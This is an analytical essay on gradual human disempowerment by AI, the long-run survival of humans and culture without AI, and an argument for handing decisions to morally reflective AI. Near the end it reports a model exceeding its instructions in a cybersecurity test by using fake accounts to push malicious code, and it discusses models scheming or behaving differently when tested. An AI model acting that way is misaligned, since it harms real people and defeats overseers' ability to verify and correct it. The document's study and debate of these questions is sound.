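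Governments that need educated workers and willing soldiers have had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI systems' use of tokens (the units of text they process), draws the same comparison. But it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs and services. Rentier states are therefore better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would become poor. Norway is a partial counterexample to the loss of influence, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

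Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers lost the people who could spread it, which limited how much harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. An early, fairly harmless case of machines passing on a cultural pattern was "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and both entered the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

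### How the losses could build on each other

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of economic and political influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop supplying goods for people because serving AI systems was more profitable.

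When a healthy institution makes up for a failing one, people can become too dependent on it. If people lost their wages, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The token tax has the same problem, because it would replace people's lost income but make the state more like a rentier state. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

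Governments would not start living on AI profits automatically. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), the state taxes income from labour at a higher rate (τ_L) than income from capital (τ_K). If labour's share of income changes by Δs, this adds

−(τ_L − τ_K) × Δs

to the pressure on the budget. With made-up tax rates of 35% and 20%, a fall of ten percentage points in labour's share would add 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, or 1.5% of output, before the government changed its taxes or spending. Automation could therefore leave a government short of money at first. To fund itself from AI, it would have to raise taxes on capital or find new ones, and citizens who could still vote would have a say in how.

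The paper proposes measuring people's influence, limiting how much AI systems may own or decide, and improving democratic processes. It argues that the limits would probably buy time at best, because each one gives up some economic value and so creates a reason to evade it. It also warns that countries with such limits could lose ground to countries without them, and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

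### Whether this answers Garfinkel

The economist Tyler Cowen raised Garfinkel's doubt about this paper in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replied that no single group was ever in control, but human preferences still shaped events more than anything else did. He argued that power required people's cooperation, and that systems that failed people badly enough eventually broke down.

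This is a good answer to Garfinkel because it doesn't require anyone to have chosen the course of history. Nobody chose farming, but the societies that outcompeted others still needed people to work their fields. Competition between societies run by AI might not favour those that keep people alive and healthy. People could therefore lose the leverage that comes from being needed, which is important even if they never controlled the future.

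But this leverage has sometimes gained people little. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved, and rulers depended on peasants for thousands of years without giving them a vote. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, stressed that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history. Liberal democracy is recent, and Duvenaud links it to the Industrial Revolution. Being needed may protect people from extermination, but to gain rights and prosperity they have usually also needed some way to withhold their work or organise.

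Kulveit and colleagues therefore make the strongest case for Garfinkel's first worry, that people will have unusually little influence over their own lives. Like him, they do not assume that AI systems will be misaligned.

### Who would own the AI

Cowen also expects that many people will own AI systems and that these systems will keep each other in check. He points out that any one person is already powerless against a society united against them, but societies seldom unite in that way. He sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would conspire against humans.

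Mowshowitz replies that the paper doesn't assume any conspiracy. Even if every AI system were obedient, competition would push owners to stop supervising their systems, until the owners played little part in what the systems did. Mowshowitz proposes adding this to the paper's argument as an explicit premise. It is a separate claim and needs its own evidence, because an owner might give up supervision and still keep the profits.

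Tom Davidson presses this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between them might drive those wages down, or governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated in a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI follows instructions is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The leaders of a few states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate, and there would be few enough of them to make cooperation manageable.

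Defenders of the paper answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may be left with nothing. Owners can also keep formal ownership but lose control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King can't decide how to spend the money. A critic objected that English kings gave up their powers after civil war and revolution, so their decline was neither peaceful nor unnoticed.

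Neither side has strong evidence about how an economy run by AI would treat its owners. But Davidson's objection mostly affects the conclusion about who would keep power, and does less to reassure everyone else. If a few hundred owners remained in charge, most people would still have lost their wages and leverage. Davidson agrees that this could happen without anyone deliberately seizing power.

Barnett asked Kulveit and colleagues whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. A group's decline can therefore be good for the world, though in this case the people who gained were other humans.

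### Resistance and the time to act

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, criticises the paper for treating people as passive. Jedlička objects that the paper's feedback loops only make things worse, when people who lose their jobs or autonomy could organise against AI. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Professionals threatened by AI may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects outcomes to vary by place, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

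These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly or reach every country at once, but weaker reasons to expect people to stop it. The Luddites' revolt had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Resistance would therefore work best early, when many people might not yet see what they could lose.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep their formal authority after losing their influence. Anyone who predicts this must still explain why voters could no longer use their powers.

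Davidson doubts that much work on the problem is needed now. A gradual process gives people time to understand it, and they could ask more capable AI systems for help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason for acting sooner. Once AI systems set the pace of business, firms need more AI just to keep up, and a country that removed AI from its army would be exposed to its rivals. After ten years, people might understand the danger better but find it much harder to address.

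The early stages may also be hard to recognise as competition between people and machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI. If the humans in those teams defer to AI in ways that don't reflect their own values, and the teams still outperform people working alone, much important work could move away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it.

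Critics have asked for a concrete story in which everyone loses power, including the rich. Davidson, though sceptical, offers one. In it, about twenty companies compete to build advanced AI, and the systems do not seek power but are not fully truthful or loyal either. Businesses profit by giving them more freedom, and people adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the belief that an AI system's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's. Many prefer assistants that play down the long-term risks. The minority who want honest advice still have to use the same flawed systems to keep up, and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but it depends on people failing to fix the systems' flaws for years, even with millions of AI researchers helping.

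## Whether biological humans and recognisable human culture would last without AI

If a fire destroys a house a week before its demolition, the owner loses a week's use of it. If the house would otherwise have stood for a century, the same fire costs far more. To judge what AI would cost humanity, we also need a baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. Let p₀ be the probability that something people value still exists at a given date without AI, and p₁ the probability that it still exists with AI. The loss due to AI at that date is

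p₀ − p₁.

If today's languages had a 5% chance of lasting 10,000 years without AI, then AI could reduce that chance by at most five percentage points. If AI made something more likely to last, the loss would be negative.

To make this comparison, the economist Robin Hanson asks readers of his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, to imagine that people somehow prevent, forever, any AI that might take control. But Carlsmith remarks that "futures without AI" is not an especially clear-cut category. In one version, technology stays where it is now, including nuclear weapons. In another, everything except AI keeps advancing, so people might edit their children's genes, live much longer, or copy their brains onto computers (brain emulation). Emulations fit in this second world because they start as copies of people, though they would be no more biological than AI systems.

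The answer also depends on how far ahead we look. Some children alive today could still be alive in a century. Ten thousand years is roughly how long people have farmed, and a million years is several times longer than our species has existed.

### What past survival shows

Nobody can calculate a human extinction rate from past human extinctions, because there haven't been any. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would leave out any that scientists have not discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start instead from how long humans have survived. They assume a constant annual risk μ from natural causes, so that the probability of surviving for t years is

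S(t) = e^(−μt).

Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction had been 1 in 87,000, a species would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long (ln 10 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115), so the true risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million, which all but rules out any higher risk. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species such as *Homo erectus*, goes back about two million years. An annual risk of 1 in 870,000 would have given it a 10% chance of lasting that long.

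The formula turns each of these risks into a chance of survival:

| Annual risk | Surviving 100 years | Surviving 10,000 years | Surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 99.3% | 49% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 87,000 | 99.9% | 89% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 32% |

Because each risk is an upper limit, each percentage is a lower limit on the chance of surviving natural hazards. The 49% is low because it comes from a test that requires near certainty, so it does not mean that humanity has an even chance of dying out naturally within 10,000 years. Under the weaker test the lower limit is 89%, and the true chance of survival is probably higher. The record of *Homo sapiens* is too short to be very informative about survival over a million years. The genus's record gives a lower limit of 32%, but this is for the survival of some kind of human, since the genus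 lasted while nearly all its species disappeared.

Any species that can study its past will find that its ancestors survived, so the record could be misleading. If developing science always took 200,000 years, every species that managed it would see a record at least that long, even if most others had died out on the way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of this bias. In the simplest, a species could become capable of science at any time by chance, and the limits changed by less than a factor of two. The change was small because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that succeeded would mostly have done so early and would see a short record. The result fails only if early success was almost impossible, which they find implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and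 western Asia.

Other evidence fits the limits. One of the higher estimates of mammal extinction rates implies that a typical species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but humans survived an exceptionally severe one 74,000 years ago.

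### Dangers that earlier humans did not face

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Even a natural hazard may be more dangerous now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a government mistaking a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

They also roughly calculate the extinction risk from nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If we assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports one estimate that war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another team expects far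 less smoke. The review concludes that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly but would leave people much less able to cope with other threats.

Estimates for engineered pandemics differ more. Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century, while the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call extinction from such a pandemic extremely unlikely, though not impossible. Part of the gap exists because Ord's figure covers all existential catastrophes, not only extinction.

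Such differences matter a great deal over long periods. If Ord's 1 in 30 applied to every century, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 10,000 years would be

(29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.4%.

At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about 90%. How long humanity would last without AI therefore depends much more on weapons and biotechnology than on asteroids. But neither figure is likely to stay constant for that long. If technology were frozen, people would keep today's weapons without getting better defences. If it advanced, they might have better vaccines but also more dangerous pathogens. In 2024, a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, because immune systems might not stop them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins suggest that technologies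 nobody has developed yet may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction.

### Falling birth rates

Humanity could also shrink without any disaster. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If women everywhere had 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and the population would fall from ten billion to ten million in about 20 generations, or 600 years.

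Birth rates are unlikely to stay the same in every group for that long. Hanson points out in *Our Big Oops* that small religious communities such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling every twenty years, and would dominate the world within a few centuries at that rate. The arithmetic is right, since the Amish numbered about 400,000 in 2024 and would reach ten billion in just under 15 doublings, or about 300 years. The projection assumes that their children keep having large families and stay in the community, which becomes harder to believe as the community grows and has to find other land and work. Still, it shows why low birth rates are more likely to change which cultures exist than to end the species, and they would not threaten humanity's survival within a century.

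### Whether humans would stay biological

Natural evolution is slow by these standards. People 10,000 years ago were biologically much like people today, although the ability to digest milk as an adult has since become common in northern Europe. Over a million years, the species itself might not last. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil studies in which the median lifespan of hominin species (humans and their close extinct relatives) is about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the record. If *Homo sapiens* faced the same constant rate of loss, it would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting another million years. Some of those species probably did not die out but changed until palaeontologists gave their descendants a different name, so a species can end without anyone dying early.

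Deliberate genetic change could be much faster. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court later sent him to prison, and most countries that regulate such editing forbid it. If technology kept advancing and the bans ended, parents could make changes within a few generations that natural selection would need thousands of years to produce. Even if each family wanted only a healthier or cleverer child, their choices could produce one or more new species after a hundred generations.

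In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we cannot assume evolution tends towards better forms of life. Many of the things people enjoy, such as humour, art, games and dancing, may have developed because they once helped people attract partners or allies. In a world of emulated human minds that could copy themselves in minutes, those who worked all the time might earn more, make more copies, and displace those who took time off. In a second scenario, emulated minds replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until nobody is conscious, while the economy continues to grow.

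Bostrom doesn't say that either outcome is likely, but he argues that under some conditions only a worldwide policy could prevent them, by changing which kinds of beings succeed in reproducing. This is the problem of competition that Assadi describes, but here it threatens what people are as well as how they live. The scenarios also show that stopping AI would not be enough to keep humanity biological, because a world with emulations might lose its biological humans almost as quickly as one with AI, and for similar economic reasons. Biological humans have a good chance of remaining much the same for 10,000 years only in the frozen world, provided they survive.

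### How fast words, religions and values change

Linguists have estimated how fast vocabulary changes, though no single number measures change in a whole culture. In 2007, Mark Pagel, Quentin Atkinson and Andrew Meade studied words for 200 basic meanings in 87 Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, Hindi and Russian. They estimated how long it takes for a word to have a 50% chance of being replaced by an unrelated one. This was about 750 years for the fastest-changing meanings and more than 10,000 for the slowest. People are slowest to replace the words they use often, such as "two". A fast-changing word would have a 91% chance of still being in use after a century, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance after 10,000 years, when some of the slowest-changing words would probably remain.

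Religions can last for thousands of years and still disappear. Egyptians worshipped Osiris for nearly three thousand years before their religion died out as Christianity spread. Particular rituals may last even longer. In 2024, archaeologists working with the GunaiKurnai people of south-eastern Australia described two small fireplaces, about 11,000 and 12,000 years old, in a cave. Each held a trimmed wooden stick smeared with fat, as in a GunaiKurnai ritual that an anthropologist recorded in the nineteenth century. If the sticks were used in the same ritual, people passed it down for some 500 generations without writing.

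Some values can change quickly. In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and in 2021, 94% did. But other attitudes persist for centuries. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, with towns where they had not. In the 1920s, people in the towns where those murders had happened were more likely to attack Jews and to vote for the Nazi Party.

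These examples don't give an average rate, partly because researchers tend to write about striking cases of persistence or change. They do suggest that some parts of a culture last much longer than others. Specific beliefs and laws can change within a lifetime, while broad practices may be almost permanent. People have been making music for at least 40,000 years, the age of bone flutes found in caves in southern Germany.

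### Hanson's argument that values would drift anyway

Value drift is change over generations in what people, or whoever succeeds them, care about. Hanson has long argued that it would carry human values far from today's even without AI. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he said that people are careful about changing things that much else depends on, yet change their most fundamental values, including those about work, family and death, "with abandon".

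Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses this to object to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As he paraphrases them, nobody can predict from an AI system's training what it will want once it is powerful, so it will probably want something worthless to us and kill us to get it. Hanson replies that the same argument would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. If it is a reason to prevent AI, it is also a reason to prevent every large change in future people.

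One answer is that AI would change faster. Hanson responds that human culture also changes quickly, and that he does not see why clock time should matter more than how much the beings involved experience. Another answer is that human desires are less flexible than those of AI systems. Hanson thinks this difference is much smaller, since culture already makes people very flexible, and gene editing and emulation would make them more so. He has accepted that AI systems could in principle have any values, but expects that in the short run they would take on roles close to those of humans and have values suited to those roles.

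Christiano disagreed with Hanson about drift. On one reconstruction of his view, people with enough information and time to reflect would converge on what they truly value, so some of what looks like drift is learning. A critic objected that values depend on whether people are rich or poor, high or low in status, and angry or calm, as well as on information, and it is unclear which of these conditions would reveal anyone's true values.

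Garfinkel replies to Hanson without relying on convergence. He thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, which AI systems need not share. People raised in almost any society will care about food, friends and children because humans evolved to, whereas developers can change an AI system's values with its next update.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose each generation's values move one unit in a random direction. After n generations they will typically be √n units from where they started. With 25-year generations, that is 2 units after a century, 20 after 10,000 years and 200 after a million. Now suppose human nature also pulls values back towards the starting point, so that each generation first loses a fraction k of the distance. The typical distance can then never exceed

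1 / √(2k − k²),

which is about 2.3 units if k is 0.1. Nobody can measure values in such units. But the model shows that even a weak pull sets a limit on drift, while without one, drift has no limit. Hanson in effect thinks k is small for people, and Garfinkel thinks it is large enough to matter for them but might be zero for AI.

Historical evidence favours Garfinkel's view in the frozen world. Despite enormous changes in technology, every known society has had families, music and rules about killing. But if people could edit the genes behind their desires, k itself would start to change, and Hanson's argument would be much stronger.

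Whether AI is subject to a similar pull depends partly on who selects the systems. A comment beneath Hanson's essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI with dogs. Breeders made dogs friendly by controlling which of them reproduced, and developers still decide which AI systems to build and release. On this view, AI values would stay near human ones as long as AI remained domesticated. Human control would then be part of the reason to expect little drift, so Hanson could not use the comparison to argue that losing control would do no harm.

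### Hanson's later worry

More recently, Hanson has argued that drift without AI is a serious danger. In *Our Big Oops* he describes culture as evolving by natural selection. Groups copy each other's behaviour, and groups whose habits work badly die out or lose their members to others. This process works only if there are many different cultures, selection between them is strong, and cultures change slowly enough for selection to keep up. He argues that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon eliminated those that went wrong. Since then, in his account, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single elite culture, peace and wealth have weakened selection, and activists have kept changing norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

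Hanson concludes that shared norms are drifting into "maladaptation", which makes the groups that hold them less likely to last. The world's population and economy might peak and decline, and innovation might stop. He exempts business and technology, where people can still experiment individually.

Hanson's best evidence is fertility, since a culture whose members have too few children will shrink unless it gains converts. His other examples, which include mental illness, excessive regulation and too much spending on education, are weaker evidence because they may be bad for people without making their culture less likely to survive. The argument also relies on an analogy with biology. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* begins its summary with the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. But cultures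 copy from each other far more easily than species do, so a single world culture might correct its mistakes by imitating whichever of its members did best.

A culture can be maladaptive and still be good. A society that gave women a free choice about having children might shrink, but it might still be better than one that grew by denying them that choice. Hanson answers that a lineage that disappears can't achieve its other goals in the long term. This is true, but it doesn't show how much freedom or comfort people should give up to last.

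If Hanson is right about the decline, the future without AI would be worse than most warnings about AI assume, and AI might even improve on it. He suggests that AI systems or emulations could restore competition between cultures if they were free to develop their own, and he has become somewhat more hopeful about solving the problem if they arrive before civilisation declines. Restoring competition would preserve a capacity for innovation, though not necessarily any human culture.

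### What "recognisable" means

English speakers today can read Shakespeare with a few notes, but they can't read *Beowulf*, which survives in a manuscript about a thousand years old, without studying Old English. Yet every generation in between could understand its grandparents. English has therefore lasted in the sense that the chain of generations is unbroken, but not in the sense that people at one end could understand people at the other.

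The same ambiguity affects culture. Human culture could pass the test of an unbroken chain for as long as people raised children, however strange it became. Whether it would pass the test of similarity to the present depends on how much detail we require. The United States in 2500 might have none of its present laws and parties but still have courts and elections. A very general description of human culture might fit a society with no humans in it. Hanson argued in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that people are giving AI systems their own tendencies towards laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy, that these systems would pass them on to later ones, and that AI systems are therefore our descendants. If "recognisable human culture" means a culture with those features, AI could preserve it after the last human had died.

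This is too generous to AI, because training a system to produce jokes doesn't show that it would keep joking when no human was there to reward it. Carlsmith similarly objects that Hanson moves too quickly from AI systems fitting into a human economy to their sharing human values. But if AI systems did keep these features, anyone who denied that the culture had survived would be assuming that a human culture must have biological humans as members. Some people do assume this, and they should say so, because their worry is then about the end of biological humans, and no evidence about AI's values could settle it.

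Whether a future culture is recognisably human also depends on who is judging. Carlsmith notes that nearly everyone is glad to have been born into the process that produced their values, so future beings' approval is little evidence that a change was good. Even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. He suggests asking whether people in the past would approve of the change after full reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, abolition would count as an improvement by Aristotle's own standards. Hanson denies that this kind of reasoning explains much of the change in values.

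The reflective test is the most useful of these for judging whether a change is a loss, because it allows for moral progress. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can ask Aristotle for his views, and people today don't know what they would think after a thousand years of reflection.

Human culture would probably pass all these tests over a century without AI, if civilisation survived. Over 10,000 years, it would probably keep its broad features but very little of its detail. After a million years, even the broad features are doubtful, because it is unclear whether *Homo sapiens* would still exist.

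### Gradual change and replacement

Most people think it matters a great deal how values change, though someone who cares only about which values exist in the end has no reason to agree. In ordinary cultural change, people live out their lives, argue with their children and pass on some of what they care about. If an AI system killed everyone, the loss of billions of lives would be terrible whatever the system went on to value.

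The moral difference comes mainly from what happens to people during the change, and speed is only a rough guide to that. The spread of farming was slow but sometimes violent. Replacement by AI could be peaceful if people preferred AI companions and had fewer children each generation, until the last humans died of old age in comfort. Nobody would be a victim in the usual sense, and the result would resemble a decline in birth rates that might have happened without AI.

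Two differences would remain. A falling human population can recover if later generations choose to have more children, but people could not easily take back an economy and a planet that AI systems already ran. Ordinary change also leaves each generation some say in what comes next. Hanson overlooks this in his point about clock time. Whether a change takes ten years or a thousand matters to the people alive now, because in ten years they would have little chance to influence it.

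### Two errors about the baseline

Comparing a future with AI to a world that stays as it is today would mean blaming AI for changes that were coming anyway. If a novelist in 2100 complained that AI had ruined English because teenagers no longer spoke like their grandparents, the novelist would need evidence that the language had changed faster than before. Some of the decline in birth rates, religious belief or local customs over the coming decades will also have other causes, which researchers would need to separate from the effects of AI. The problem is worse for claims about the distant future. Anyone who says that AI would deprive humanity of a million years of its present culture has to explain why humanity would otherwise have kept that culture for so long.

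The opposite error is to excuse a fast loss because a slow one was likely anyway. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* mocks the view that, since nobody can guarantee that future humans will share our values, "we should be pretty ok with being murdered" by machines within a decade. Forethought, a research organisation that argues for a handover to AI, makes a milder argument of this kind. It points out that values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so alien values are "not a unique downside" of letting AI decide. That is a fair comparison of distant futures, but it leaves out what happens before then.

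Carlsmith adds that even if human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, it would not follow that we should accept this. Anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to influence how human values change, as well as AI. He thinks people could do this without fixing today's values in place, by leaving room for changes they would approve of on reflection, but he admits to some discomfort about trying to shape what later generations will want.

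The size of the loss depends on how early AI ends humanity. Even on the pessimistic assumption that humanity faces a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe every century, forever, it would last another 3,000 years on average. If AI ended humanity in the next decade, nearly all of those years would be lost, even though the chance of surviving for 10,000 years without AI was only about 3%.

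## Whether better decisions would justify a handover to AI

Most people choose an accountant for the results and don't mind that somebody else fills in the forms. If they judged governments the same way, they would have no reason to keep making important decisions themselves once AI systems made better ones. People may also be entitled to decide for themselves whatever the results, but whether they are is a separate question from whether a handover would turn out well.

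Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that it could. The name is a pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems could become more virtuous than people, more capable and much faster.
2. If humans stay in control, they will probably make grave moral errors, above all in how they treat digital minds.
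3. Human values will drift over long periods unless somebody locks them in, which would be worse.
4. Humans who only took advice from AI systems would still make many of these errors.
5. People should therefore hand most important decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality and revise their values for good reasons.

The argument for the first premise is that evolution shaped human character without regard for morality, while developers can train AI systems with moral aims in mind, so AI systems need not stop at a human level of honesty or compassion. The argument for the second is that nearly every past society oppressed some of its members, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no such mistakes. Moral mistakes would matter even more if they affected digital minds, because people could create enormous numbers of them. Even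 someone who doubts that a computer could be conscious might therefore expect most future suffering and happiness to occur in digital minds.

Bentham's Bulldog imagines humanity giving up power gradually. Countries might grant political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber human voters, much as each generation takes over from the last.

### Six conditions and a division of the universe

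AI systems would have to meet six conditions before people handed over most of the critical decisions:

| Condition | What people would need to see |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, from their behaviour when they could misbehave or from study of their inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and skill that professional philosophers rate above that of the best humans |
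| No lock-in | Willingness to change their values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current systems lack |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to humans before they take most decisions |
| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period in which humans make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI |

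Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a compromise in which humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AI systems would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care much more about what happens near Earth than about distant galaxies, so both sides could get most of what they want.

This compromise would protect people's daily lives better than a complete handover. Some people would still be horrified if the AI systems filled distant galaxies with vast populations whose lives were barely worth living, and Bentham's Bulldog grants that this might happen. The compromise also needs someone to enforce it. If AI systems controlled nearly all the resources, humans would keep the solar system only as long as the systems honoured the agreement, so the compromise depends on the first condition as much as the handover does.

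### How confident people would need to be

Let G be the value of the future if people hand over to AI systems that are as good as they seem, B its value if the systems turn out to be bad, and H its value if humans stay in control. If p is the probability that the systems are good, a handover has the better expected outcome when

pG + (1 − p)B > H, or p > (H − B) / (G − B).

If G is 100, B is 0 and H is 60, people should hand over only if they are more than 60% confident that the AI systems are good. Bentham's Bulldog would put H far lower. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future that follows a compromise between reasonable moral theories has less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steers by moral values has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If good AI systems would produce the best future and human control would produce an unsteered one, H is below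 1 and the threshold falls below 1%.

Taken alone, that result would justify a handover to AI systems even if they were almost certainly bad. The threshold rises again, to about 50%, if bad systems might fill the universe with suffering rather than just waste it, so that B is −100. People can also wait and run more tests, so it makes sense for Bentham's Bulldog to demand strong evidence even with such a low estimate of H.

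The estimate depends on the disputed view that a future using a hundred times more resources well is about a hundred times better. Someone who thinks a flourishing civilisation around one star already achieves most of what matters would put H much higher and have little reason to gamble.

### Whether people could verify an AI system's character

Cotra's eight-year-old heir had no reliable way to tell an honest manager from a schemer, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI developers can't yet reliably verify their systems' character either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, but mainly because the models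 were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought Anthropic's evidence was not nearly enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report.

This kind of reassurance would be useless for a handover, because the fifth condition requires AI systems vastly more intelligent than people, and nobody could argue that such systems were too weak to do much harm.

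A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have realised they were being tested. Until researchers can tell which explanation is right, passing such tests is weak evidence that a model has good character.

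Bentham's Bulldog accepts that nobody should hand control to AI systems before solving alignment, and suggests handing over more as the evidence improves. Bentham's Bulldog expects that within 500 years people will either be dead or know whether they have solved alignment. That leaves out a third possibility, in which people are alive and fairly comfortable under AI systems whose aims they have misunderstood. It also matters whether people learn the answer before or after handing over control.

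Even a perfect test would eventually go out of date, because the third condition requires the systems to keep changing their values. A test in 2040 would only show what a system valued then. To trust the system in 2090, people would also need evidence about how it revises its values and what it would conclude from arguments nobody has thought of yet. A reader of the essay raised a related problem. If alignment means sharing human values, and moral reflection shows that those values are wrong, the system must either stop being aligned or ignore what it has learned.

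Very thorough testing also faces a moral obstacle. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. For example, to find out how a system behaves when it believes it is unobserved, researchers have to deceive it, perhaps thousands of times. This might wrong the system if it is the kind of being whose interests the handover is supposed to protect.

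An AI's good character would not be enough if somebody could change it. Companies and governments can retrain AI systems, which they can't do to a president, and anyone who secretly retrained them after a handover would control every institution the systems ran. If digital minds could vote, a company might also create millions of them to vote for its interests. Bentham's Bulldog proposes building the governing systems through an international project, or requiring systems from several developers to agree before they act. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to take over, but would protect less against mistakes that the systems shared because their developers had used similar data and methods.

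### Whether people could correct mistakes afterwards

If verification is imperfect, people would want to be able to reverse the handover. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to include a legal process for this, comparable to a constitutional convention, but also questions whether human control is any less likely to lock in mistakes, since humans have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. Starting with human control that may later pass to AI is not obviously less risky than starting with AI control that may later be returned.

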